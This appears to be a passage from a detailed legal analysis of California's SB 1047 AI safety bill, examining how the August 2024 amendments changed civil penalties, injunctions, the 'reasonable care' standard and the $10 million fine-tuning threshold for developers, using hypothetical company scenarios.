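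As a result, the bill treated auditors more strictly than developers in one respect. An auditor who knowingly wrote that the example company had run a test it had skipped could have owed a civil penalty even if nobody was in danger. If the company's chief technology officer made the same false claim in the statement of compliance, the company would have owed one only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk.

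For an honest developer, the August changes to reporting probably added more work than they removed. Having to start audits earlier was likely to be the largest new burden, and publishing safety protocols would have exposed weak ones to outside criticism. Removing the perjury penalty most benefited officers who were willing to lie. It also gave honest officers some peace of mind, though they had been in little danger of conviction if they checked what they signed.

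## August 2024: when the Attorney General could sue and what for

The August amendments changed what a court could do about a developer's violation before any harm occurred. Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for such a violation, but a court could order a model shut down or deleted only if it had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Under the final text, a violation of the safety rules in section 22603 that had caused no harm could lead to an injunction but not a civil penalty.

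The Attorney General kept the power to sue over any violation. Section 22606 of the enrolled text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), let him "bring a civil action for a violation of this chapter" and listed what he could recover. Of the items on that list, only the developer's main civil penalty was tied to harm or imminent risk.

### What changed for each remedy

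| Remedy | 3 July text | Enrolled text | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty for violating section 22603 | For any violation from 1 January 2026 | Only if a violation from that date caused death, bodily harm, property harm or theft, or was an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Eased |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent | The same | None |
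| Injunction | Only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk | No express condition | Mostly tightened |
| Orders to modify, shut down or delete a model | Named, with the same condition | Not named, but possible as an injunction or other relief | Mixed |
| Damages and punitive damages | Available, with no delay until 2026 | The same | None |
| Attorney's fees and costs | Recoverable by the state | The same | None |
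| Suits by the Labor Commissioner | Over whistleblower violations that also broke the Labor Code | Not mentioned | Slightly eased |

The final text narrowed the penalty clause by requiring harm or an imminent risk, and by requiring that it result from the violation itself. Suppose the example company files its compliance report two months late, and in the meantime a criminal uses its model to commit fraud. The company would owe no penalty under the final text because the late report did not cause the fraud. Under the July text, it could have owed up to $20 million for the late filing alone.

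However, any bodily harm, property damage or theft was enough, even if it was not a critical harm. A violation that caused a few thousand dollars of damage therefore carried the same maximum penalty as one that caused a catastrophe.

The phrase "imminent risk or threat to public safety" was more ambiguous. The Attorney General might have argued that "imminent" described only the risk, so any threat to public safety was enough. A developer could have answered that this reading would undo the amendment, since almost any serious breach of a safety law threatens public safety in some sense.

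Other violations could still lead to penalties without harm. A computing cluster operator that failed to identify a customer training a covered model could owe up to $50,000 for a first violation. The customer could train that model without any safety protocol and owe no penalty, as long as the omission caused no harm or imminent risk. A developer that retaliated against a whistleblower could owe a separate penalty set by the Labor Code. (The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gave $50,000 as the fine for whistleblower violations too, but the enrolled text used the Labor Code's figure.)

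The final text set no limit on damages and did not specify who would receive them, whereas the June text had provided for damages "to persons aggrieved". According to the sponsors' summary, damages were meant to redress harms caused by violations. The bill allowed punitive damages under section 3294 of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, so carelessness alone would not normally have been enough.

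### How large the penalties could be

For the illustrative company, the caps stayed at $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The caps depended on the cost of training, not the amount of harm. The developer of a model that cost just over the $100 million floor to train would have faced caps of slightly more than $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

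The $60 million cap applied separately to each later violation. If the example company committed three violations and each caused harm, it could owe $20 million for the first and $60 million for each of the others, or $140 million in total. The bill capped total penalties for related violations by auditors and cluster operators at $10 million, but it had no such cap for developers.

The bill's text did not make clear when a violation counted as "subsequent". If one incident revealed that a developer had neglected both security and testing, the state could have called the second failure a subsequent violation. The developer could have replied that the higher penalty cap was meant for developers that broke the rules again after a court had penalized them.

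### Injunctions without an express condition

Calvin described the change to injunctions as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law. Under that law, he wrote, a court can grant an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury, so the bar is "high but reachable when truly necessary". He may have overstated the Attorney General's burden, because courts may presume that a likely violation harms the public when a statute expressly authorizes a public official to seek an injunction.

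The usual test would have made some orders easier to obtain than under the July text. A court could have acted on a serious threat that was not yet imminent, such as a company's plan to publish the weights of an untested model in three months. It could also have ordered a modest remedy, such as requiring the company to write the missing protocol, without first finding that the model was dangerous.

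The July condition had been easier to meet in another respect, because any property damage the model had caused in the past satisfied it. Under the final text, a developer that had already fixed the problem would have had a good argument against an injunction, since injunctions are normally meant to prevent future injury.

The final text no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies, which addressed CalChamber's April objection to model deletion. But it did not prohibit such orders. A court could still grant an injunction and any other relief it considered appropriate, and another section required courts to construe the bill liberally to carry out its purposes.

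If the Attorney General had asked for deletion, the developer could have argued that the Legislature removed the word because it did not want courts to order it. The state could have replied that the July list only gave examples of relief, so removing some of them did not necessarily remove the court's power to order them. Foley & Lardner's summary had described the list that way, including orders to modify, shut down or delete a model among the forms of relief a court could grant.

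A court would probably have tried a narrower order before making a company delete a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the company had skipped its tests, the court could have suspended the release until the company ran them, and deletion would have been hard to justify. Still, developers had lost the July text's express protection and would have had to rely on the court's judgment.

### The reversal since February

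In February, the bill required harm or an imminent risk for a preventive order but not for a civil penalty. By the end of August, it required harm or an imminent risk for a civil penalty but no longer for a preventive order.

Like the February version, the 5 June text allowed preventive orders only after one of several listed harms, such as injury or theft, or when public safety was at imminent risk. In the enrolled text, nearly the same list limits penalties instead of preventive orders.

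The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not make this change in June. Its staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), described the harm condition as applying to injunctions, damages and shutdown orders, and mentioned no such condition for penalties. That description was too broad, because the bill then applied the condition only to preventive orders. The 3 July text also did not apply the condition to penalties.

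LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists no version between 3 July and 19 August, so the reversal must have come in one of the two August amendments. The 19 August version almost certainly made the change, because Calvin's overview, written before the new text appeared, already described both the limit on penalties and the simpler rule on injunctions. The floor amendments of 22 August kept the change.

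Each version had a rationale. In February, Wiener had restricted the remedies that could destroy a company's product but allowed ordinary fines for ordinary violations, as many regulatory laws do. The August version distinguished prevention from punishment. A court could stop a dangerous practice early, but the developer would pay a penalty only if the practice had caused harm or was about to.

### Reports that suits before harm had ended

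Some accounts described tighter limits on the Attorney General than the amended text contained. Brookings wrote that he could now sue only "once critical harm is imminent or has already occurred". Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, relying on TechCrunch's coverage, reported that he could sue only for injunctive relief after an event.

Neither account matches section 22606. It listed the remedies separately, and the words about harm appeared in the first item but not in the one for injunctions. If every suit had required harm, the separate penalties for auditors and cluster operators would have made little sense, because they applied to violations that harmed nobody.

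Brookings also overstated the harm required for a penalty, referring to critical harm. Mowshowitz made the same mistake, though he was otherwise closer to the text. He wrote that a developer could be fined if its violation caused or materially enabled critical harm, and that otherwise there was "only injunctive relief". He was right about injunctions, but a penalty required only some bodily harm, property harm or theft, or an imminent risk. The sponsors' summary was correct on both points.

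The reports were mistaken, but the Attorney General did lose some power. Before any harm or imminent risk, he could no longer make a developer pay anything for breaking the safety rules except the state's legal fees. He could ask for an injunction or for declaratory relief, a court's formal ruling on what the law requires of the parties. A court would have been unlikely to award a penalty under the general clause on "any other relief" when a specific clause withheld it.

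### Three cases

Suppose the illustrative company trains its model in 2026 without writing a safety and security protocol. Nobody misuses the model, and there is no sign of immediate danger. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $20 million, but the company could have resisted an injunction by pointing out that its model had harmed nobody. Under the final text, the company would owe no penalty, and the Attorney General would ask for an order requiring it to write the protocol and delay the release until the protocol was in place.

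The Attorney General's case would be strongest if the company was about to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards, and weaker if the model was still running on the company's own machines, where a later court order could stop it.

The company might risk ignoring the rule until someone sued, since the court would probably just order it to comply. But if the model was expected to earn $2 million a day, a ten-day delay would cost $20 million in revenue, as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation. The company might also have to pay the state's legal fees, and it would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed the order.

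The Attorney General could seek a penalty by arguing that releasing an untested model was itself an imminent risk. But he would need evidence, and a company that had run no tests would have produced little of it. A company that had tested its model and found a serious danger would have left a much clearer record, so on this point the final text favored careless developers over those that looked for problems.

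In the second case, the company's protocol strictly limits who can copy the model's weights. Managers ignore the limits to save time, and an intruder uses an employee's account to steal the weights. Because the company violated its duty to implement the protocol as written, and the violation led to a theft, the Attorney General could seek up to $20 million even if the thief never used the model.

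The penalty clause gave the company little support for arguing that it was the victim. The clause covered "theft or misappropriation of property" without requiring that the property belong to someone else, whereas it specified bodily harm "to another human". A better defense would be to show that the intruder would have succeeded even if managers had enforced the limits, since the violation would then not have caused the theft.

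A court could also order the company to repair its security. Deleting the company's own copy of the model would not affect the stolen one. If the thief used the model to steal $3 million from bank customers, the damages might be $3 million, and the penalty could be nearly seven times that.

Suppose the company releases the model without adequate safeguards, and criminals use it to attack a power grid, causing a critical harm with $500 million of damage. The maximum penalty would still be $20 million for a first violation, or 4 percent of the damage, and $60 million for a later violation, or 12 percent. The company could also owe damages as high as the full loss, plus punitive damages if it had acted with malice, for example by deliberately hiding what it knew.

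To collect these sums, the state would have to prove that the company had violated the bill and that the violation had caused the harm from the attack. A company that had met its duties would owe nothing under the bill, no matter how much damage the attack did.

Victims could also sue under ordinary negligence law, which the bill left in place. The bill's main addition in this case was therefore to let the Attorney General bring a single action, recover a penalty and use the company's protocol and audit reports as evidence.

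### Whether penalties after harm would deter developers

Anthropic had argued in July that enforcement before any harm would be premature, because developers were still learning how to prevent catastrophes. Calvin cited the same concern to explain the new limit on penalties. A developer that could owe $20 million whenever the Attorney General disagreed with its precautions might choose measures that were easy to defend in court over measures that worked better. The Attorney General was also more likely to make a poor decision than before, because the office would no longer have the Frontier Model Division's advice.

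This is a good argument against penalties for disputed technical judgments. It is much weaker when a company has written no protocol, since the Attorney General needs no special expertise to notice that a required document is missing. Anthropic itself had accepted enforcement before harm in that situation. The final text allowed an injunction but no penalty, so Wiener gave developers more on penalties than Anthropic had asked for.

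Brookings called the change the most significant amendment to the bill and said it "significantly decreases the protective power" of the law. A penalty that depends on harm may deter too little. For example, suppose a precaution required by the bill costs $3 million and lowers the chance of the $500 million attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected damage, so society gains if the company pays for it.

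If the company considered only the $20 million penalty, the precaution would save it an expected $200,000, too little to justify the cost. Full liability for damages would raise the expected saving to $5.2 million and make the precaution worthwhile. But if the company could pay no more than $200 million before going bankrupt, the expected saving would be only $2 million, and taking the risk would again be cheaper.

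Under the July text, the company could have owed the penalty for skipping the precaution even if no attack followed. If it expected the maximum penalty of $20 million, a more than 15 percent chance of being caught would have justified spending $3 million on the precaution. Annual audits would have made detection fairly likely.

Supporters of the amendment could reply that the calculation assumes the state knows which precautions are worth their cost. If the state demanded a useless precaution, the July penalty would have pushed the company to spend $3 million on it. Supporters could add that the largest developers could pay $500 million in damages without going bankrupt, so the threat of liability would affect them more than it would a smaller company.

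The low threshold for harm also made the penalty more useful than press reports suggested. Serious carelessness may cause a minor theft or some property damage long before it contributes to a catastrophe. After each such incident, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty based on the cost of the whole model. Even without an earlier incident, he could have asked a court to stop an unsafe release.

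These replies are most convincing for a developer whose carelessness leaves visible signs. They are less convincing for the rare disasters that SB 1047 was written to prevent, because a model might cause no smaller accidents first, and even a very large company could not pay for casualties on the scale of a pandemic. An injunction could prevent such a disaster only if the Attorney General learned of the danger in time and persuaded a judge that it was real. The July penalty would have given the company a financial reason to follow the rules even when neither was likely.

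## August 2024: from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The August amendments limited penalties and also changed what counted as a violation of section 22603. Previously, a developer's protocol and tests had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model was safe enough. The amended bill instead required the developer to take "reasonable care", the standard courts apply in ordinary negligence cases. This was the second change of standard in three months, as "reasonable assurance" had replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" in the June exemption.

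Calvin said the standard changed because models can behave in unexpected ways, so nobody can foresee every harm, and because reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law, the branch of civil law that deals with injuries. Anthropic had used the phrase "reasonable care" in its July letter.

### The old and new wording

Only two of the developer's duties had used "reasonable assurance", although Calvin wrote that the phrase changed "throughout the bill". The enrolled text, as LegiPlex reproduces it, used "reasonable care" in five duties. The other three had contained some form of the word "reasonable" before the change.

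| Duty | Wording before August | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the protocol | Following it had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | It had to specify protections that would meet the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" one |
| Testing | Specific tests and results "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model and its derivatives did not pose such a risk | A testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether they did |
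| General duty before training | "Other reasonable measures" to prevent unreasonable risks | "Reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" |
| Safeguards before release | "Reasonable safeguards" to prevent critical harm | "Reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" |
| Tracing harm to the model | Ensure this "to the extent reasonably possible" | "Reasonable care" to ensure it, still only "to the extent reasonably possible" |

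The middle column is based on the 20 June text, as given in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In Foley & Lardner's summary of the July text, the protocol's aim was still reasonable assurance.

The changes to the last three duties were small. Suppose a developer's filter for blocking requests for help with weapons has a hidden defect. The Attorney General could have argued under the old wording that a defective filter was not a reasonable safeguard, but under the new wording the developer could answer that it had chosen and tested the filter carefully.

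The new clause on the protocol referred to the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a dangerous model, but no other clause stated that duty in those words. A court could have read the clause as creating the duty or as referring to the existing duty in negligence law. The final text also dropped the June definition of reasonable assurance and did not define reasonable care, so courts would have relied on earlier negligence cases for its meaning.

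Reasonable care was not enough to meet some duties. A developer had to be able to shut its model down promptly, and it had to "ensure" that its staff implemented the protocol as written. If an employee skipped a required test despite good supervision, the company might still have broken the second rule. Brookings described the final bill as requiring reasonable care in "creating and following" a protocol, which made the duty to follow it sound more lenient than it was in the text.

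The August amendments also changed the harms a developer had to guard against, from those a model "caused or enabled" to those it caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the criminal could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer would not be responsible.

Another amendment, by contrast, broadened the bill's coverage by narrowing its exclusion for harms from publicly accessible information. The final text limited the exclusion to information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably access. Calvin explained that a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon would not be exempt merely because an expert could have found the papers.

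### Confidence in a result, or care in reaching it

"Reasonable assurance" is a term from auditing. Before giving an opinion on a company's accounts, an auditor must collect enough evidence to be highly confident, though not certain, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Accountants also offer a cheaper service, called "limited assurance", in which they mostly ask questions and look for implausible figures.

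SB 1047 borrowed the term "reasonable assurance" from auditing, where it describes the level of confidence auditors reach by comparing finished accounts with detailed accounting rules. A developer had to write a protocol that gave this assurance about a model it had not yet trained, in a field with few agreed tests.

Reasonable care has a much longer history in California law. Section 1714 of the Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited this rule as existing law in its April analysis of SB 1047. For an AI company, the "reasonable person" in negligence law is a reasonable developer of very large models, with the knowledge such a developer should have.

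A standard of assurance concerns how confident a developer can be that its model is safe, while a standard of care concerns how the developer behaves. The two usually require similar work, because both call for evidence about the model's safety. They can also be closer in law than they sound. Federal securities law, for example, requires public companies to have accounting controls that provide "reasonable assurances", which it defines as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs.

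The difference matters most when good tests leave real doubt. Suppose the illustrative company runs every test its outside experts can suggest to check whether its model would help someone build biological weapons, and the experts split evenly on whether it would give a novice substantial help. The company would have lacked reasonable assurance under the July text, however hard it worked, but under the final text it could show that it had tested with reasonable care.

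However, the company might still not have been free to release the model, because reasonable care sometimes means not going ahead. For example, a reasonable person who cannot tell whether a bridge will hold does not open it to traffic, even after a thorough inspection.

### The ban on releasing a dangerous model

Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model or derivative if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The August amendments did not add "reasonable care" to this subdivision.

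On a literal reading, the ban depended on the model rather than the developer's conduct, so a company could take every reasonable precaution, misjudge the danger and still violate it. The August amendments added four factors for judging reasonable care, in section 22606(b), but these did not clearly apply to the ban because they concerned only whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care as required in Section 22603".

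A developer could have replied, with good reason, that negligence law also covers unreasonable risks and judges them by what people could have known at the time. On that reading, a danger that nobody could have foreseen would not make a release unlawful, and a careful developer would rarely violate the ban.

In the 20 June text, the ban applied if a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm; in the enrolled text, it applied if a model "will" cause or materially enable one. This change slightly favored developers, since "can" might have drawn attention to what a model could do under the worst conditions. The enrolled text also extended the ban to a company's internal use of its own model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance.

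Critics and supporters who discussed only the change from assurance to care therefore left out what may have been the bill's strictest rule. A developer with serious unresolved doubts about its model could meet the duty to test carefully and still be legally barred from releasing it.

### The four factors and their origin

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive". They came from the February bill, which directed the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions and gave it five factors to consider.

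| Factor in the enrolled text | Related factors in February | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the protocol | Its rigor and detail; the quality of its safeguards, tests and other precautions for the relevant hazardous capability | Merged into one general factor |
| How faithfully the developer implemented and followed it | Whether the developer and its agents complied, and whether full compliance might plausibly have avoided the harm | No mention of whether compliance would have prevented the harm |
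| Whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models | The same comparison, limited to rigor and detail | Also compares how well developers implemented their protocols |
| Quality and rigor of the developer's investigation, documentation, evaluation and management of risks | How carefully it investigated, documented and measured risks, as far as the state of the art allowed | Adds risk management; drops the reference to the state of the art |

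The August amendments gave the factors legal force by writing them into the statute, so a court would have had to treat them as relevant. In February they had only guided the drafting of the instructions.

The February instructions were for lawsuits from people injured by a hazardous capability, while the August factors applied to the duties in section 22603, which only the Attorney General could enforce under the bill. A court hearing a victim's negligence suit could have considered the August factors, but the bill did not require it to.

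Because the factors were "not conclusive", the quality of a developer's protocol could not decide a case by itself. A court could also consider matters missing from the list, such as the cost of a precaution or a warning from an employee. Mowshowitz mentioned only two of the factors in his short summary, the quality of the protocol and whether the developer had followed it. He left out the comparison with other developers, which was potentially the most important factor for the industry.

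### A danger that every developer missed

Suppose the example company tests whether its model can help attack critical infrastructure. Outside experts connect the model to common hacking tools, as all the company's rivals do with theirs, and find nothing alarming. The company follows its protocol, records the results and releases the model. A year later, criminals connect the model to specialist software for running water plants. The model finds and exploits weaknesses at dozens of plants, causing $600 million of damage. No researcher or rival had warned about this combination.

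Under the July wording, the main question would be whether the protocol and its tests had provided reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The company would point out that assurance does not mean certainty and that none of its tests had found a problem. The Attorney General would answer that the bill named attacks on infrastructure among its harms, and that the company had no evidence about the software that runs it. It would not help the company that its rivals also lacked this evidence, because several companies can share the same unjustified confidence. The Attorney General would probably win, though not easily.

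Under the August wording, the company would probably win. Its protocol was sound and comparable to others, its staff had followed it, and its records were good. The Attorney General would have to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently, but nobody in the field had thought of the missing test. Unless the court read the release ban literally, the company would owe nothing under the bill.

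Now suppose that one of the company's testers had asked to try the water-plant software, but managers refused because the test would have cost $2 million and no rival ran it. Assume that a reasonable estimate at the time would have been a 1 percent chance of such an attack and a 50 percent chance that the test would lead the company to prevent it.

Courts and scholars often describe this kind of decision with a formula from the judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

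B < P × L

Here the test would have reduced the probability of the $600 million loss by half of 1 percent, which lowers the expected loss by $3 million. The test would have cost only $2 million, so the company would have failed to take reasonable care even though it had done as much as its rivals. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty and damages because harm had followed.

Nobody in 2024 could have reliably estimated the chance of such an attack, so the calculation is less precise than it looks. A court would more likely have asked whether the tester's warning was specific and credible, and whether managers had a better reason for refusing than their competitors' usual practice.

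### Whether the bill still added to negligence law

AI developers in California already had to take ordinary care under section 1714. Supporters could cite this duty to argue that the amended bill imposed no unfamiliar burden, and skeptics to argue that it now offered little new protection. SC Media reported that Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the August changes "window dressing" on X, meaning that they had not answered the bill's opponents.

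The skeptics were largely right about the standard. A court applying the final text would have used much the same reasoning as in an ordinary negligence case. But the bill attached that standard to duties that negligence law does not impose. A company does not normally have to write a safety plan, publish it, keep its test records or hire an auditor just because it might injure someone. Under SB 1047, a developer could have violated those duties before anyone was hurt, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to make it comply.

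The bill would also have helped the state in cases where victims might struggle to sue. California courts limit negligence claims for purely economic losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income lost because of a gas leak, since they had suffered no injury or property damage. A cyberattack that stopped factories for a week could cause many losses of this kind. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek "monetary damages" without mentioning such a limit, although a court might have applied it anyway.

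The bill could also have helped victims prove negligence. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant violated a safety law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The "reasonable care" duties would have added little, because a victim who proved a violation would already have proved carelessness. The specific duties, such as writing a protocol, would have been more useful. A victim might have relied on a missing protocol instead of hiring experts to explain what a careful developer would have done, but would still have had to show that its absence caused the harm.

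California has since confirmed that developers cannot avoid negligence law by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, which bars this defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the system. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, so the company in the first version of the water-plant case could have made its best argument, that nobody knew of the danger.

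### Whether the standard fell

*California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), described the change as "relaxing the language" on safety. That was accurate for the protocol and the tests. A developer no longer had to show that its evidence justified confidence in the model, and the Attorney General could no longer win just by showing a large gap in that evidence, but also had to show that a reasonable developer would have filled it.

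Yet reasonable care can be a demanding standard, because the care required rises with the danger. Under California's standard jury instructions, people must be extremely careful when they deal with dangerous items or activities. A developer whose model might help cause mass casualties would have had to do far more than a company selling a photo editor. Under the four factors, courts would also have had to look closely at how the developer had investigated risks.

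The amendment therefore probably lowered the standard only modestly for most developers. It lowered the standard more for a company that still did not know whether its model was safe after testing it thoroughly. Few companies would have been in that position, but they would have been the ones building the most capable models, whose dangers were hardest to measure.

In exchange, developers got a more familiar rule. Courts have applied "reasonable care" for well over a century, but none had decided what "reasonable assurance" meant for an AI model. A developer's lawyers could have consulted cases about engineers, drug makers and others who handle serious risks.

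One critic quoted by SC Media thought the new wording was less clear, asking "Who evaluates this? A government board?" Under the bill, a court would decide, and the Attorney General would have to bring the lawsuit and prove the case. The Board of Frontier Models had no power to rule that a company had been careless.

The critic's worry was stronger in practice, because a familiar legal standard does not tell a company how many experts should test its model for biological risks, or for how long. Courts usually settle such details over many lawsuits, but the disasters that SB 1047 addressed are rare. SC Media also reported an objection that the bill was "premature" because the industry had no standardized security frameworks. Without them, each side would have relied on expert witnesses, and a judge or jury would have decided after the harm, when the missed danger looked obvious.

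The Government Operations Agency's first safety guidance was not due until 1 January 2027, so until then the most concrete evidence of what reasonable developers did would have come from the developers themselves.

### Comparison with other developers

The third factor made that evidence directly relevant, because it let a court consider whether a company's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with similarly powerful models. Only a few such companies existed in 2024. If all of them had skipped an expensive test, each could have cited the others to show that skipping it was normal.

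Negligence law has long addressed this problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs at the time had none, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. California juries may also consider an industry's customs without having to follow them. The words "not conclusive" would have given courts the same freedom under SB 1047.

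That freedom would have been harder to use against AI developers than against tugboat owners. Radios were cheap, and anyone could understand what they did. The Attorney General would have needed experts to show that every leading AI company tested its models badly, and many of the people who understood the tests worked for those companies. He would also have had to persuade a court that a practice was careless even though the world's best-funded specialists had all adopted it.

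The comparison could also have raised standards. Developers would have had to publish their protocols, so if one company adopted a better test, the Attorney General could have cited it against companies that had not. A better protocol would also have helped its developer in court. Companies with the weakest protocols would have had a strong reason to improve, but the leading company would have had less reason, because matching its rivals would usually have been enough to defend itself and going further would have cost money.

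The February bill had been stricter on this point. It required a company making a positive safety determination to keep up with whichever rival knew the most about the risks. The final text had no such rule. A court could still have treated one company's published discovery as a warning to the others, but it could also have weighed the fact that most of them had ignored it.

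## August 2024: the $10 million fine-tuning threshold

The duty of reasonable care fell on a model's developer. Someone who fine-tuned another developer's model could also count as a developer if the fine-tuning used a large amount of computing power. In August, Wiener also added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

The change concerned how to divide responsibility when a company lets others modify its model. Suppose the example company publishes its weights, a second company fine-tunes them on chemistry data, and a criminal uses the result to make a weapon. The original developer may never have heard of the second company, though it supplied most of the model's ability. The second company chose the new data but may lack the money and staff to test for weapons risks. If a rule reduces one company's responsibility, either the other company must take on more or nobody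 is responsible.

### From no threshold to two tests

Under the February text, no amount of fine-tuning made someone responsible for a new model, and all requirements fell "on the original developer", according to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*. The 25 percent test of 5 June set the first limit. On 20 June, the privacy committee replaced it with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and expressly made any model fine-tuned with more than that a new covered model.

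The two June rules set the same threshold for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For one trained with 10^27, the 25 percent test would have allowed 2.5 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning, more than eight times the fixed figure. Under the fixed rule, developers of the very largest models therefore stopped being responsible for fine-tuned versions sooner. The fixed rule also let fine-tuners check from their own records whether they had reached the threshold. Under the 5 June text, they had needed to know the original developer's total and "divide by four", as Mowshowitz put it.

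The 20 June rule had no dollar figure, and the Frontier Model Division could have changed the threshold number of operations starting in 2027. In principle, it could have lowered the threshold enough for a small startup to become a developer by fine-tuning a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted this flexibility because a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, and researchers might later learn how much it takes to make a safe model unsafe.

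The August amendments kept the flexible compute threshold but added the $10 million floor, which no agency could change. Calvin said the floor would protect the open-source ecosystem and promised that runs costing less would "never produce obligations under the bill".

The table applies each rule to three fine-tunes of the illustrative company's model. At the company's price of about $1.33 per 10^18 FLOP, the fine-tunes use 3 × 10^24, 9.75 × 10^24 and 3.975 × 10^25 FLOP.

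| Text | Fine-tuning needed for a new model | $4 million fine-tune | $13 million fine-tune | $53 million fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No amount was enough | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative |
| 5 June | More than 25 percent of the original compute (here 3.75 × 10^25, or $50 million) | Derivative | Derivative | Not a derivative, but covered only if it met the tests for any other model |
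| 20 June | At least 3 × 10^25 (here $40 million) | Derivative | Derivative | New covered model |
| Enrolled text | At least 3 × 10^25, costing more than $10 million | Neither, on a literal reading | Derivative | New covered model |

### Summaries that gave only the dollar figure

Many accounts of the final bill mentioned the $10 million threshold but not the required number of operations. Fortune (2024) reported Wiener's assurance that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. This was accurate for companies below those amounts, none of which were developers, but a company could spend more without becoming a developer. A reader would have concluded that the company behind the $13 million fine-tune had to write a safety protocol and hire an auditor, when it had no developer duties.

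Mowshowitz used the same shorthand at the start of his guide and added the compute test further down. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gave both figures.

At the illustrative price, the dollar test did not affect who became a developer. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations cost $40 million, so any run that passed the compute test also passed the dollar test. Ten million dollars bought only 7.5 × 10^24 operations. The dollar test would have mattered only if the price had fallen to a quarter of the illustrative one, about 33 cents per 10^18 operations.

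### Real prices in 2024

Actual cloud prices support the same conclusion. The standard chip for training large models in 2024 was Nvidia's H100, which can perform almost 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that, or about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. Specialist cloud companies rented out H100s for roughly $2 to $4 an hour, so 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost between $42 million and $84 million. The rent would have had to fall to about 47 cents an hour for the cost to be $10 million.

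Jack Clark's rougher and lower estimates, of $70 million or $110 million for 10^26 operations, imply a cost of $21 million or $33 million at the compute threshold for fine-tuning. Even at $21 million, prices would have had to fall by more than half before the $10 million test excluded any model that met the compute threshold.

Mowshowitz expected compute prices to fall that far by January 2027, which would have required a three-quarters drop from the illustrative price in under two and a half years. He also thought that few fine-tunes would ever reach either threshold. If prices had fallen to a fifth of the illustrative price, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost $8 million, and a fine-tuner would have had to use more than 3.75 × 10^25 operations to pass $10 million and become a developer.

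From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could also have changed the result by moving the compute threshold, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. Lowering it to 8 × 10^24 operations would have made the $13 million fine-tune a new covered model. At the illustrative price, lowering it below 7.5 × 10^24 would not have covered any more fine-tunes, because those using less compute than that would have cost less than $10 million.

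Raising the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations would have made the $53 million fine-tune a derivative again and returned responsibility for it to the original developer. Mowshowitz thought a very high threshold would matter little in practice, because the original developer would clearly not have materially enabled what such a heavily modified model did. His argument is plausible if the fine-tuning created the dangerous ability, but not if it mainly removed safeguards from an ability the model already had.

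### What passed to the fine-tuner

The company behind the $53 million fine-tune would have had the full duties of a developer, even though it had not seen the model's original training. It would have needed a protocol, security measures and a shutdown capability before it started fine-tuning, and audits and annual statements later.

The developer's maximum penalty for a first violation was unclear. The bill capped it at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power "used to train the covered model". The cap was $5.3 million if that meant only the fine-tuning, or $25.3 million if it also included the original training.

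The privacy committee's staff had written in June that responsibility "switches over" to the fine-tuner at the threshold. The enrolled bill did not fully transfer responsibility, because no clause ended the original developer's duties. The original developer's protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a harmful way. The Attorney General could also have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" any harm the new one caused.

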